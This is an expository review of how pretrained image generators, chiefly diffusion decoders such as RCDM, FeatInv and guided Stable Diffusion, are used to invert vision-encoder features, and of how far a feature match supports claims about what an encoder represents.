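# Using pretrained image generators to study what vision encoders represent, and how far a feature match can be trusted

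## Turning a feature vector back into images

A vision encoder is a trained neural network that maps an image to a fixed-size list of numbers, called the image's feature. Programs that classify, search for or caption photographs often work from the feature alone, so they can't use anything the encoder leaves out. Nobody can look at a list of 2,048 numbers and tell whether it records the colour of a car.

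Feature inversion is one way to find out what an encoder represents. A researcher takes the feature of a real image as the target feature, produces other images whose features are close to it, and looks at what those images have in common. Early attempts adjusted pixels directly. Many recent ones use a pretrained image generator, the technology behind text-to-image tools, because its output looks like photographs and people can interpret it. A generator used this way is called a generative decoder. However, both the generator and the encoder under study shape the images, and a viewer cannot tell by looking which one is responsible for a given detail.

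### Encoders and their features

ResNet-50 is the most common encoder in this literature. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as one of a family of convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output. The family's new feature was the shortcut connection, which adds a block's input to its output and makes very deep networks trainable. ResNet-50 shrinks a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels in stages to a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. It then averages over the 49 positions to get one vector of 2,048 numbers, and a last layer turns this vector into scores for the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Researchers who want an encoder usually drop the last layer and keep the vector.

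A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into square patches and maps each patch to a vector in one linear step. The vectors then pass through a stack of attention layers, where each patch's vector can take in information from all the others. The feature may be a single vector for the whole image or the full grid of patch vectors.

Encoders differ in their training task as well as their architecture. ResNet-50 learns to sort images into a fixed list of categories, while CLIP learns to match images with text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false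 ones. They used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion false pairings per batch. Training places an image and a fitting caption near each other in a shared space. CLIP's image encoder comes in ResNet and ViT versions, and its features have 1,024 numbers in the ResNet-50 version, 512 in ViT-B/32 and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14.

Self-supervised encoders are trained without labels or captions. The most successful recent family is trained to produce similar features for altered versions of one image, such as two different crops or recolourings. The training criterion applies to the output of a small network, the projector, which sits on top of the main network, the backbone. Practitioners usually discard the projector after training. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, note that backbone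 features often beat projector features at ImageNet classification by 10 to 30 percentage points, and ask what the backbone retains that the projector loses. This is a typical question for feature inversion, because a classification score shows that the features differ but not how.

### Why many images share one feature

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. A ResNet-50 feature stored as 32-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so on average at least 2^1,138,688 images map to each possible feature value. Nearly all of these images look like static, so the count proves that different images share the same feature, but not that any two photographs do.

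Training also makes collisions, or near-collisions, among photographs likely. A classifier has to give the same answer for a dog on the left and a dog on the right, and the simplest way to do so is to leave the dog's position out of the feature. When Radford and colleagues tried to find duplicate pictures with CLIP's own features, they found that feature similarity and visual similarity could disagree in both directions. Photographs of different soccer balls, or of different flowers of one species, had almost perfect feature similarity, while two copies of the same picture of fur or stripes, resized by different algorithms, could have surprisingly low similarity.

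Write $f$ for the encoder, $X$ for the set of images under consideration and $\varphi_0$ for the target feature. The preimage set of $\varphi_0$ is the set of all images that the encoder maps to it:

$$P(\varphi_0) = \{x \in X : f(x) = \varphi_0\}$$

Generated images practically never hit a target exactly, so the working definition allows a tolerance $\delta$:

$$P_\delta(\varphi_0) = \{x \in X : \|f(x) - \varphi_0\| \le \delta\}$$

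A toy encoder shows how much depends on $\delta$ and on $X$. Its inputs are the 16 two-by-two images whose pixels are each black (0) or white (1). Its feature is the pair of row sums, top row first. The source image has a single white pixel, at the top left, so its feature is (1, 0). The only other image with that feature has a single white pixel at the top right. Someone who saw both images would correctly conclude that the encoder registers the white pixel's row but not whether it is on the left or right.

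With a tolerance of 1, the set grows to eight images, half of all there are:

| Feature | Distance from (1, 0) | Images with this feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4 |

Both row sums vary across these eight images, so a viewer who treated all eight as matches would conclude that the encoder does not register rows. The choice of $X$ matters as much. If pixels can also be grey, with any value between 0 and 1, infinitely many images match exactly, including every image with a top row of the form (s, 1 − s) and a black bottom row. Almost none of them are in the original collection of 16.

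Even an encoder that loses no information can have a large preimage set if features only have to match within a tolerance. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, point out that the patch step of the ViT they studied is an invertible linear map, so each output has one exact preimage. But the inverse is ill-conditioned, so a small error in the feature becomes a large error in the image. They trained a small network to do the inversion instead.

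### How a diffusion model makes an image

The generators in recent work are mostly diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the form that most later systems build on. It starts from a process that destroys images. Over 1,000 steps, the process shrinks the image $x_0$ slightly each time and adds a little Gaussian noise, whose variance $\beta_t$ rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. There is no need to run the steps one by one, because a single formula gives the result at any step $t$:

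$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $(1-\beta_i)$ over the first $t$ steps. At step 1,000 the factor in front of the image is about 0.006, so the result is practically pure noise.

A network learns to undo this through training. The procedure picks a training image, a step $t$ and a noise pattern $\epsilon$ at random, mixes the image and noise by the formula, and gives the network the mixture and the step number. The network outputs $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise.

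To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales, and adds a small amount of new noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

The schedule sets the size of the added noise, $\sigma_t$, and the last step adds none. Every run gives a different image because the starting point and the added noise are both random. Without other constraints on the sampler, the images follow the generator prior, the distribution that the model learned from its training data.

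Solving the mixing formula for $x_0$ gives an estimate of the finished image at any point along the way:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The best guess under a squared loss is an average, so early in the run this estimate is a blurry average of all the images that could have produced the noisy input. It sharpens as the noise falls. Some generative decoders pass the estimate through the encoder mid-run and use the result to guide generation.

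Running diffusion directly on pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved it into a compressed space. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and expands it again. The diffusion model then learns to produce only latents, and the expanding network turns the finished latent into pixels in one pass. Stable Diffusion, the best-known system of this design, uses a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers for an image of 512 × 512 pixels, a 48-fold reduction. Attention layers connect the text prompt to the denoising network, and with an empty prompt the model generates images without a text condition.

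The compressing half of the autoencoder is part of the generator and is separate from the encoder under study. The expanding half affects how the final image looks. Rombach and colleagues trained it partly against a second network that scores how real small patches look, which keeps the output sharp. Crisp fur in a generated image may therefore come partly from this last stage, regardless of what the target feature contains.

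### From pixels to generators

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, inverted features by searching over pixels. Their method starts from random noise and changes the image by gradient descent to reduce the distance between its feature and the target, plus a penalty on extreme pixel values and on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. On a close copy of AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier, the remaining distance rarely exceeded 20% of the average distance between the features of two different test images. At the last layer it was 8.5%, and it fell to 5.3% with a penalty a hundred times weaker. But when they lowered the penalty considerably, the images barely resembled natural ones.

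The penalty only crudely captured what photographs look like. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced it by training a second network to output the source image from its feature, with squared pixel difference as the loss. The ideal output under that loss is the expected pre-image, their term for the average of all natural images that could have produced the feature, weighted by how common they are. For the toy encoder, with its two equally common matching images, this average is a grey top row over a black bottom row. Blur therefore shows what the feature leaves undetermined. The method took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the pixel search.

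The two methods gave conflicting reconstructions from AlexNet's higher layers. The pixel search lost the colours and positions of objects, while the inverse network kept the colours and rough positions. Both results can be correct, because colour may vary freely across all the images that match a feature and still be predictable across the natural images among them.

In a follow-up, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, separated the two aims. One kind of inverse returns an image whose feature matches the target. The other returns the original image. They tried to serve both with a loss of three parts: pixel difference, feature difference, and an adversarial term from a network trained to tell generated images from real ones. Their measurements for AlexNet's first fully connected layer show how far the aims diverge (100%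 is the error of an image drawn at random from the test set):

| Method | Error in pixels | Error in the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 80% | 19% |
| Inverse network, pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
| Inverse network, all three losses | 55% | 48% |

The network that reproduced pixels most accurately generated images whose features were four fifths as far from the target as those of a random photograph. Its blurry averages summarize the preimage set fairly well, but most lie outside it. The three-part loss produced sharp, realistic images whose features matched the target only moderately well.

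Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, then used these generators to find realistic images that strongly excite a single neuron. They searched over the generator's input instead of over pixels, so the search could return only images the generator can produce. To test whether this restriction would hide what a neuron responds to, they trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes plus altered copies of those 1,000 classes. The altered images were cut into quarters and shuffled for one classifier, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator throughout, the images for neurons of the altered classes came out cut up, miscoloured or washed out. The images could thus reflect what the neuron had learned despite the generator's bias towards realism,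 at least for gross alterations and for networks of the architecture the generator was trained on. Image quality dropped for other architectures, including ResNet-50.

These generators return only one image per feature, so they cannot show how images with the same feature differ. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered adding random noise as an input, but their loss does not reward varied outputs, and their training data contain only one image for each feature. Diffusion models generate images from random noise, so they can produce different images for the same feature. Bordes and colleagues trained one that takes the feature as an input. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, instead steered an unmodified Stable Diffusion towards the target feature during sampling.

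### The argument behind the images

To get from such images to a claim about an encoder takes an argument with four premises:

1. The generated image has nearly the target feature.
2. It is the kind of image for which the encoder's response is informative.
3. What it shows comes from the feature and not from the generator.
4. Presence, absence or constancy of an attribute in such images therefore shows whether the encoder encodes it.

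Bordes and colleagues interpret their samples in the final step by the rule that what all samples for one feature share is encoded, and what varies greatly among them is not. Shirahama and colleagues instead emphasize how closely the features match. They argue that small measured distances make a precise analysis possible, and they object that a decoder that merely takes the feature as input includes no check of how close its output's feature is to the original.

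A good match is not enough by itself to show what an encoder represents. If pixels in the four-pixel example can be grey, even an exact match may look like nothing in the collection, and the encoder's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary images. Or suppose the generator has only ever produced images with a black right column. Every exact match it returns then has its white pixel on the left, and a viewer who applies the rule of Bordes and colleagues will wrongly report that the encoder registers which side the white pixel is on.

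Even if a property stays constant across the generated images, it can be unclear whether the feature encodes it, as the 2015 experiments showed. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted hand-designed features such as HOG, which records the directions of edges. They computed these from greyscale copies of the images, so the features contained no colour. The inverse network still coloured grass and trees green, usually correctly. A perfect generator of natural photographs would do the same, because grass with that texture is nearly always green. But recolouring the lawn without changing its greyscale values would not change the feature. HOG therefore encodes the green in the sense that the colour can often be inferred from the feature among natural photographs, but not in the sense that the feature responds to the colour.

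## Decoders trained to take features as input

One way to get images with a chosen feature is to train a generator that takes the feature as an input. Training pairs are easy to make, because running the encoder on any image $x$ yields its feature $f(x)$. The denoising network then receives the feature along with the noisy image and the step number, and training minimizes the ordinary diffusion loss with one more argument:

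$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, f(x))\|^2$$

The feature lowers the loss because it carries information that the noise has hidden. When the image is almost pure noise, the feature is the only clue to what the original shows. After training, a researcher supplies a target feature at every denoising step.

### What the training loss leaves out

If training were perfect, this would be enough. The lowest possible loss belongs to a network that predicts the average noise given its three inputs, and a sampler that runs on those predictions draws images like those in the training set that have the target feature. Real networks fall short of this optimum, and the loss treats errors that change the feature no differently from errors that leave it alone. Rearranging the formula for the estimated finished image $\hat{x}_0$ gives

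$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2 = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\|x_0 - \hat{x}_0\|^2$$

The loss is the squared error in pixels, or in latents if the model works on latents, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level. Suppose a decoder for the four-pixel example puts the white pixel at the top right instead of the top left. It gets two pixels wrong, but the feature stays the same. Putting the white pixel at the bottom left also gets two pixels wrong and gives the same loss, but it changes the feature from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The encoder never processes the decoder's images during training.

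The training data cannot make up for this, since they usually contain only one image per feature. A network with enough capacity to memorize them could return the same training image every time it received that image's feature. For a new feature, the variation among samples depends on how the network generalizes from nearby features. IC-GAN, a generator from 2021, gets more variety by pairing each feature with up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in the training set, but its images then come from a wider neighbourhood than the preimage set.

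### RCDM

Bordes and colleagues named their decoder RCDM, short for representation-conditioned diffusion model. They took over the architecture of an existing pixel-space diffusion model and let the feature in through its normalization layers. Such a layer takes one channel of the network's internal values, $y$, subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and then rescales and shifts the result. In RCDM the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ depend on the feature $h$:

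$$y' = \gamma(h)\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta(h)$$

The feature can therefore strengthen, weaken or shift a whole channel, but it cannot target individual positions in the image. Before a ResNet-50 feature reaches these layers, a fully connected layer reduces it from 2,048 numbers to 512. This linear map discards at least 1,536 directions, so two features that differ only along those directions produce identical images from the same noise. Training should keep the directions that help most with denoising, which may not be the ones a researcher wants to study.

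Each encoder, and each level within it, needs its own RCDM. To compare backbone and projector, Bordes and colleagues trained a separate decoder on the features of each. They interpreted the samples using their rule that content common to the samples is encoded and content that varies is not. Samples from backbone features stayed close to the source photograph, including the animal's pose and size. Samples from projector features varied far more and sometimes changed class. Consistent with this, linear classifiers for four self-supervised encoders reached 69% to 75% accuracy on ImageNet from backbone features and 61% to 65% from projector features.

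Bordes and colleagues also altered the source image before encoding it and looked for the alteration in the samples. With backbone features from Dino and SimCLR, two self-supervised encoders, the samples reflected changes in the object's scale, in the background's colours and from colour to greyscale, but not vertical shifts. These results contradict the assumption, often made by researchers, that self-supervised training makes backbone features invariant to the alterations it uses, such as recolouring. With projector features, the samples still reflected changes in scale, but not in greyscale or background colour. Barlow Twins, another self-supervised encoder, was an exception, as its projector samples looked much like its backbone samples apart from a weaker response to colour changes.

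Comparing samples from the original and altered sources is more informative than looking at a single set, because the same decoder produces both sets and any systematic difference between them must come from the feature. Adversarial images show this dependence on the feature more clearly. Bordes and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of a dog photograph so that a classifier would label it a lion. With a supervised encoder, the RCDM samples showed lions, even though the altered photograph still looked like a dog. With self-supervised encoders, the samples continued to show dogs until the alteration was plainly visible.

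RCDM also helped explain a training failure. A self-supervised encoder was trained with cropping as its only augmentation. A linear classifier using its features reached 95% accuracy on training images but only about 20% on new ones. RCDM's samples for a photograph of a guitar had the right colours but none of the guitar's shape, which suggests that the encoder had learned little beyond colour and texture.

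Content missing from the samples is harder to interpret, because the decoder may be unable to reproduce something the feature contains. Bordes and colleagues gave an RCDM trained on ImageNet the Dino features of segmentation masks, flat-coloured maps that mark the road, cars and buildings in a street scene. The samples were poor likenesses, which by the reading rule would mean that the features lacked the layout of the masks. The researchers then trained another RCDM on such masks, leaving the encoder unchanged, and its reconstructions almost matched the originals. The features had therefore contained the layout, but the decoder trained only on photographs could not reproduce it. The researchers recommend training or fine-tuning the decoder on the kind of image it will be used to generate.

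The method and the rule are still in use. In *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025), Tang, Yu and colleagues built a system that searches for images using a reference photograph and a written change, such as "in origami style". Its predictor estimates the features of whatever the reference photograph lacks. To show that the predictor works, they trained an RCDM decoder on the predictor's averaged output for 350,000 iterations and displayed samples from several random seeds. The samples contained the requested content, for example a *Star Wars* print on a shirt. Tang and colleagues restate the rule in both directions, although content shared across samples can also come from the generator itself.

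### The rank test

To test whether RCDM's images have the right features, Bordes and colleagues encoded the generated images and ranked the photographs in the ImageNet validation set by their distance from each one. If the source photograph comes first, the generated image has rank 1. They report the mean rank and the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank and equals 1 if every source comes first:

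| Encoder | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Dino | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 5.65 | 0.69 |

For the four self-supervised encoders, the generated image is almost always closer to its own source than to any other photograph in a set of 50,000. This rules out a decoder that ignores the feature or uses it only to pick the right class, but it doesn't show that the feature match is close. By the triangle inequality, the source is certain to be the closest photograph whenever the residual is less than half the distance from the target to the nearest other photograph. If the photographs lie far apart in feature space, the source can therefore be the closest even when the residual is large.

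The spacing also explains much of the difference between encoders. Supervised training maps images of the same class to similar features, while many self-supervised methods push different images apart. Bordes and colleagues say this is the likely reason the supervised encoder has worse ranks, since a small error in its features is enough to change the nearest neighbour. The table therefore cannot show that RCDM matches Dino features more closely than supervised ones.

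They did measure distances for individual examples. With Dino features, the generated images were closer to the source than its nearest neighbours in the ImageNet training set, and closer than flipped, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the source. However, Shirahama and colleagues measured RCDM's distances on a ResNet-50 and describe its images as plausible but distant from their targets.

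### FeatInv and the spatial feature map

RCDM takes ResNet-50's averaged feature vector as input. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trains decoders on the grid of feature vectors before averaging, where each vector's position indicates which part of the image it describes.

They also froze the weights of a pretrained generator, MiniSD, a version of Stable Diffusion for 256 × 256-pixel images. A trainable attachment called a ControlNet steers it. This attachment consists of copies of the generator's own blocks, which receive the feature map as an extra input and add their output to that of the frozen blocks. The connecting layers start with zero weights, so the combined system initially behaves exactly like the original generator. For ResNet-50, interpolation first enlarges the 7 × 7 grid to 32 × 32, and then a small convolutional network converts the 2,048 numbers at each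 position into the 320 that the generator uses. The text prompt is always the same and asks for "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image".

FeatInv is also trained to predict noise, and its loss has no term for the output's feature. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs for each encoder. Shirahama and colleagues object that training a diffusion decoder takes too much computation for most researchers, citing 150 to 1,000 GPU-days for the model whose architecture RCDM uses. FeatInv needs about four or five GPU-days, though on newer hardware, because it reuses a pretrained generator.

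Neukirch and colleagues tested three classifiers: ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and SwinV2, a vision transformer. They reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten per class, from the spatial grid, then repeated this with decoders that received only the average vector, copied to every position. Cosine similarity is the median over the grid positions. Class agreement is how often the classifier's top class for the source image is among its top five for the reconstruction, and the figure in brackets is how often it is the top class for both. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of two sets of images in the feature space of a separate network, and lower is better.

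| Encoder | Decoder input | Cosine similarity | Class agreement | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grid | 0.40 | 87% (63%) | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt | Grid | 0.61 | 94% (76%) | 7.14 |
| SwinV2 | Grid | 0.57 | 95% (81%) | 11.56 |
| ResNet-50 | Average | 0.09 | 47% (22%) | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt | Average | 0.18 | 42% (18%) | 31.01 |
| SwinV2 | Average | 0.14 | 47% (23%) | 36.21 |

The grid decoders do better on every measure. Part of the gap in cosine similarity may come from the scoring method. If it compares features position by position for the average-vector decoders too, it penalizes them for missing a layout that their input did not contain. But this cannot explain their low class agreement. ResNet-50 computes its class scores from the average vector alone, so an image with exactly the right average would always keep the source's top class. Images from the average-vector decoders kept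 it in 22% of cases, so most of them missed the average vector by enough to change the top class.

Neukirch and colleagues conclude that reconstructions from averaged features are too unreliable for studying a model's structure. RCDM's ranks suggest that their decoder is partly at fault, since RCDM also receives an averaged vector but is much better at producing images whose features match the source's. RCDM trains its entire generator to use that vector, whereas FeatInv feeds it through an attachment designed for spatial input. The averaged version of FeatInv also relies heavily on the text prompt. To produce natural-looking images, it needed a guidance scale (the factor by which the sampler exaggerates the prompt's influence) of 8, compared with 1.75 for the grid version.

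Even the high agreement figures for the grid are weaker evidence than they seem, because a decoder that extracted only the class from the feature could score about as well as FeatInv. Neukirch and colleagues had MiniSD generate baseline images from class names alone. ResNet-50 ranked the named class among its top five for 89% of these images, ConvNeXt for 92% and SwinV2 for 93%. The two measures are not identical, because the baseline compares the classifier's output with the name in the prompt, while the FeatInv figures compare it with the classifier's own answer for the source image. The cosine similarities are more informative about the individual image, and they are moderate. A similarity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of 52 degrees between the two vectors, and 0.40 to 66 degrees.

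The reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 reproduce colours and fine detail, while those from ResNet-50 mostly get the objects and their arrangement right but miss colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to the encoders' feature spaces. However, in their own ablation, replacing the small convolutional network that converts SwinV2's grid with an attention-based module lowered cosine similarity from 0.57 to 0.37 and top-five agreement from 95% to 79%, even though the encoder and its features were unchanged. Changing the decoder can thus make about as much difference as switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt.

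A decoder that accepts arbitrary feature maps can also show the effect of editing one. Neukirch and colleagues use an existing method to split each feature vector into a sum of parts, $\phi = \sum_i \phi_i$, in which each part lies in its own linear subspace and stands for a candidate concept. To see what concept $c$ stands for, they shrink its part to a quarter:

$$\phi' = \sum_{i \neq c} \phi_i + 0.25\,\phi_c$$

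They then decode $\phi$ and $\phi'$ from the same random noise, measure how much each pixel's colour changes, and take the median over five pairs. Because both images in a pair start from the same noise, their differences come from the edit. For ConvNeXt features of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the three concepts changed the sky and background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves.

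However, an edited feature map may not match any natural image, and the decoder will still return a picture. Shrinking a concept worked better than enlarging it, perhaps because enlarged vectors exceed any in the decoder's training data. Blends of two feature maps had a similar problem. The cosine similarity between a blend and the feature map of its reconstruction was typically lowest when the two maps were mixed equally. Neukirch and colleagues call for a way to detect feature maps outside the decoder's range.

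### One average image or many samples

RCDM and FeatInv draw random samples, whereas an inverse network trained on squared pixel error aims for the expected pre-image, the average of the natural images that share the feature. Let $m$ be this average and $V$ the expected squared distance of those images from it. If $x$ is the source image and $x'$ an independent random draw from the same images, then

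$$\mathbb{E}\|x - m\|^2 = V, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|x - x'\|^2 = 2V$$

A flawless sampler thus has twice the squared pixel error of a flawless averaging network. Yet every one of its samples has the target feature, while the average usually does not. (The four-pixel encoder is an exception. It only adds up pixels, so the grey average of its two matching images still has the right row sums.)

Rathjens and colleagues give an example of how pixel error misleads. They compared two ways to train averaging networks for transformers. One trains a network to map the feature straight back to the image. The other, modular inversion, trains a small network to undo each stage of the encoder and then chains these networks together. For features from the last stage of the Swin transformer, the direct network had the lower pixel error (0.018 against 0.029), but the Swin classifier correctly labelled only 17%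 of its reconstructions, compared with 46% of the modular ones. The direct network fills in missing information with grey, structureless regions. The modular networks also average, but over values inside the encoder, and later networks in the chain turn those averages into something that looks more like an object.

A reconstruction may show a recognisable object and still misrepresent the source image. Rathjens and colleagues recoloured objects in photographs and inverted the features of DETR, an object detector that passes the output of a ResNet-50 through a transformer. A green stop sign was still green in reconstructions from the ResNet-50 stage, but red in those from DETR's later stages. Reconstructions from a ViT kept the altered colours throughout. The red could have come from the inverse network, which was trained on ordinary stop signs, so the researchers also tested the models' performance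 on recoloured images. DETR detected objects as well as before, while the ViT's classification accuracy dropped. These performance results don't depend on a decoder, and they are consistent with DETR discarding colour.

Random sampling is older than diffusion decoders. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, inverted logits, the class scores that a classifier computes just before turning them into probabilities. Their decoder was a GAN, a generator that learns by trying to fool a second network, the discriminator. It received the 1,000 logits through normalization layers, as RCDM later received its features, along with 120 random numbers. The discriminator scored an image $x$ for the logits $z$ by

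$$D(x, z) = (w_1 + W_2 z)^\top\, \Psi(x)$$

where $\Psi$ is a deep network and $w_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. The $w_1$ term judges whether the image looks real, and the $W_2$ term whether it fits the logits. This loss does reward agreement with the target, which noise prediction does not, but the judge is a learned substitute for the classifier and not the classifier itself.

The reconstructions, at 64 × 64 pixels, showed that logits retain far more information than the class. Colours, textures and backgrounds mostly survived. New random numbers changed the object's pose, size and position and often mirrored the image left to right, but never top to bottom. Teterwak and colleagues interpret these variations as information that the classifier had discarded, and warn that subtler variations may not appear if the discriminator has not learned to detect them. Reconstructions from a robust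 classifier, one trained to withstand adversarial changes, were closer to the source image than those from an ordinary classifier. Four human judges preferred the robust classifier's reconstructions in 76.5% of comparisons.

They then passed the reconstructions back through the classifier. For source images it had labelled correctly, the robust classifier gave the reconstruction the same label in only 54% of cases, and the ordinary classifier did so in 49.3%. A reconstruction with the same logits as its source would have kept the label, so about half of these reconstructions had features on the wrong side of a class boundary, even though they could pass for the original at a glance.

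### Generators built on frozen encoders

Since 2025, developers have also used the same components to build image generators. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the compressing half of a latent diffusion model's autoencoder with a frozen vision encoder. The diffusion model learns to generate the encoder's feature grids, and a separately trained decoder turns each grid into pixels. Many researchers had thought such encoders unsuitable because they discard fine detail.

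Zheng and colleagues measured reconstruction by the FID between the original and reconstructed ImageNet validation images. Decoders for frozen encoders scored 0.16 (MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches), 0.49 (the self-supervised DINOv2) and 0.53 (SigLIP2, trained with text). Stable Diffusion's autoencoder did worse, at 0.62. The result is less surprising given how large the features are. A grid of 256 vectors with 768 numbers each has 196,608 numbers, as many as there are colour values in a 256 × 256 image and 96 times as many as in the averaged ResNet-50 vector.

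However, FID does not measure whether each reconstruction keeps the details of its own source image. It compares two sets of images, so shuffling the reconstructions among the sources would not change the score. A decoder can also lower its FID by inventing convincing texture. In these experiments, a larger decoder improved the score from 0.58 to 0.49 on the same DINOv2 features, while encoders of three sizes all scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Zheng and colleagues infer that even the small encoder preserves enough detail. But the scores could also mean that FID depends more on the quality of the decoder than on the content of the feature.

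The decoder's loss combines pixel differences, a perceptual difference computed by a separate network, and an adversarial term for realism. *RAE-AR* (2026) combines the same terms for a different type of generator. Neither loss includes the frozen encoder's feature of the output, so a low loss does not establish a feature match.

The detail a decoder can recover also depends on which encoder layers it receives. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that frozen encoders contain low-level detail, and improves reconstruction by combining the last several layers. Some of the detail recovered this way may be missing from the final layer, which most applications use.

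In *One Layer Is Enough*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compressed DINOv2's feature grid from 1,536 numbers per position to 32. One decoder rebuilds the original features from the compressed grid, and another turns the rebuilt features into pixels. The training loss compares features only before an image is produced, by measuring the rebuilt features against the originals. A linear classifier made for the original features scored 86.17% on the rebuilt ones, against 87.00% on the originals. Gao and colleagues concede that the reconstructed images are less faithful than those of autoencoders trained directly for reconstruction.

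## Steering a pretrained diffusion model towards a target feature

The guided decoder of Shirahama and colleagues runs the encoder on its own images throughout generation, whereas trained decoders never do so during training. At every step, it measures how far the emerging image's feature is from the target and uses the gradient of that distance to correct the step. Stable Diffusion stays unmodified, so switching encoders only requires replacing one component.

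### Guidance on the estimated clean image

Encoders are trained on clean images, so their features for a half-noisy image are not very informative. Earlier guidance methods therefore trained a classifier on noisy images or retrained CLIP on them, which takes a lot of compute. In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) avoided this training by giving the encoder the estimate of the finished image, $\hat{x}_0$, instead of the noisy image. The estimate is blurry early in the run, but they found that it still gives a usable signal. Using Stable Diffusion, they guided images with CLIP, a segmentation network, a face recogniser and an object detector, none of which had been trained on noisy images.

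Their method has two kinds of guidance. Forward guidance computes the gradient with respect to the noisy latent by backpropagating through the denoising network. Backward guidance first searches for a change to the estimated clean image that reduces the loss, then converts this change into a correction of the predicted noise. Each gradient takes less compute because it skips the denoising network. Shirahama and colleagues tried backward guidance but dropped it because it barely reduced the distance and often corrupted the image.

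### One guided step

Let $z_t$ be the noisy latent at step $t$. The predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean latent, $\hat{z}_0$, by the same formula as for $\hat{x}_0$. Stable Diffusion's expanding network, $D$, turns this estimate into an image. The encoder $f$ computes the image's feature, and the loss is the squared distance to the target $\varphi_0$:

$$\ell = \|f(D(\hat{z}_0)) - \varphi_0\|^2$$

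Between these two operations, the program scales and rounds the pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255, as saving the image would. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient calculation treats it as if it left the values unchanged. The simulation is slightly off. For CLIP, the simulated image's feature differs from that of the saved and reloaded image by a squared distance of about 0.011.

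The gradient $g = \nabla_{z_t}\ell$ runs back through the encoder, the expanding network and the denoising network. Its raw size varies widely, so Shirahama and colleagues rescale it to the length of the predicted noise. They then clip extreme values and add the result to the prediction with a weight $w$:

$$\tilde{g} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\|\epsilon_\theta\|}{\|g\|}\,g\right), \qquad \epsilon' = \epsilon_\theta + w\,\tilde{g}$$

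The ordinary sampling formula then uses $\epsilon'$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta$, with $\sigma_t = \sqrt{\beta_t}$ as the size of the added noise.

The sign in front of $w$ should be a plus, although Shirahama and colleagues print a minus. The sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so adding the gradient to the prediction moves the latent against the gradient, which reduces the distance. With a minus, each step would push the feature away from the target. Since the researchers report close matches, the error is presumably in the text and not in the program.

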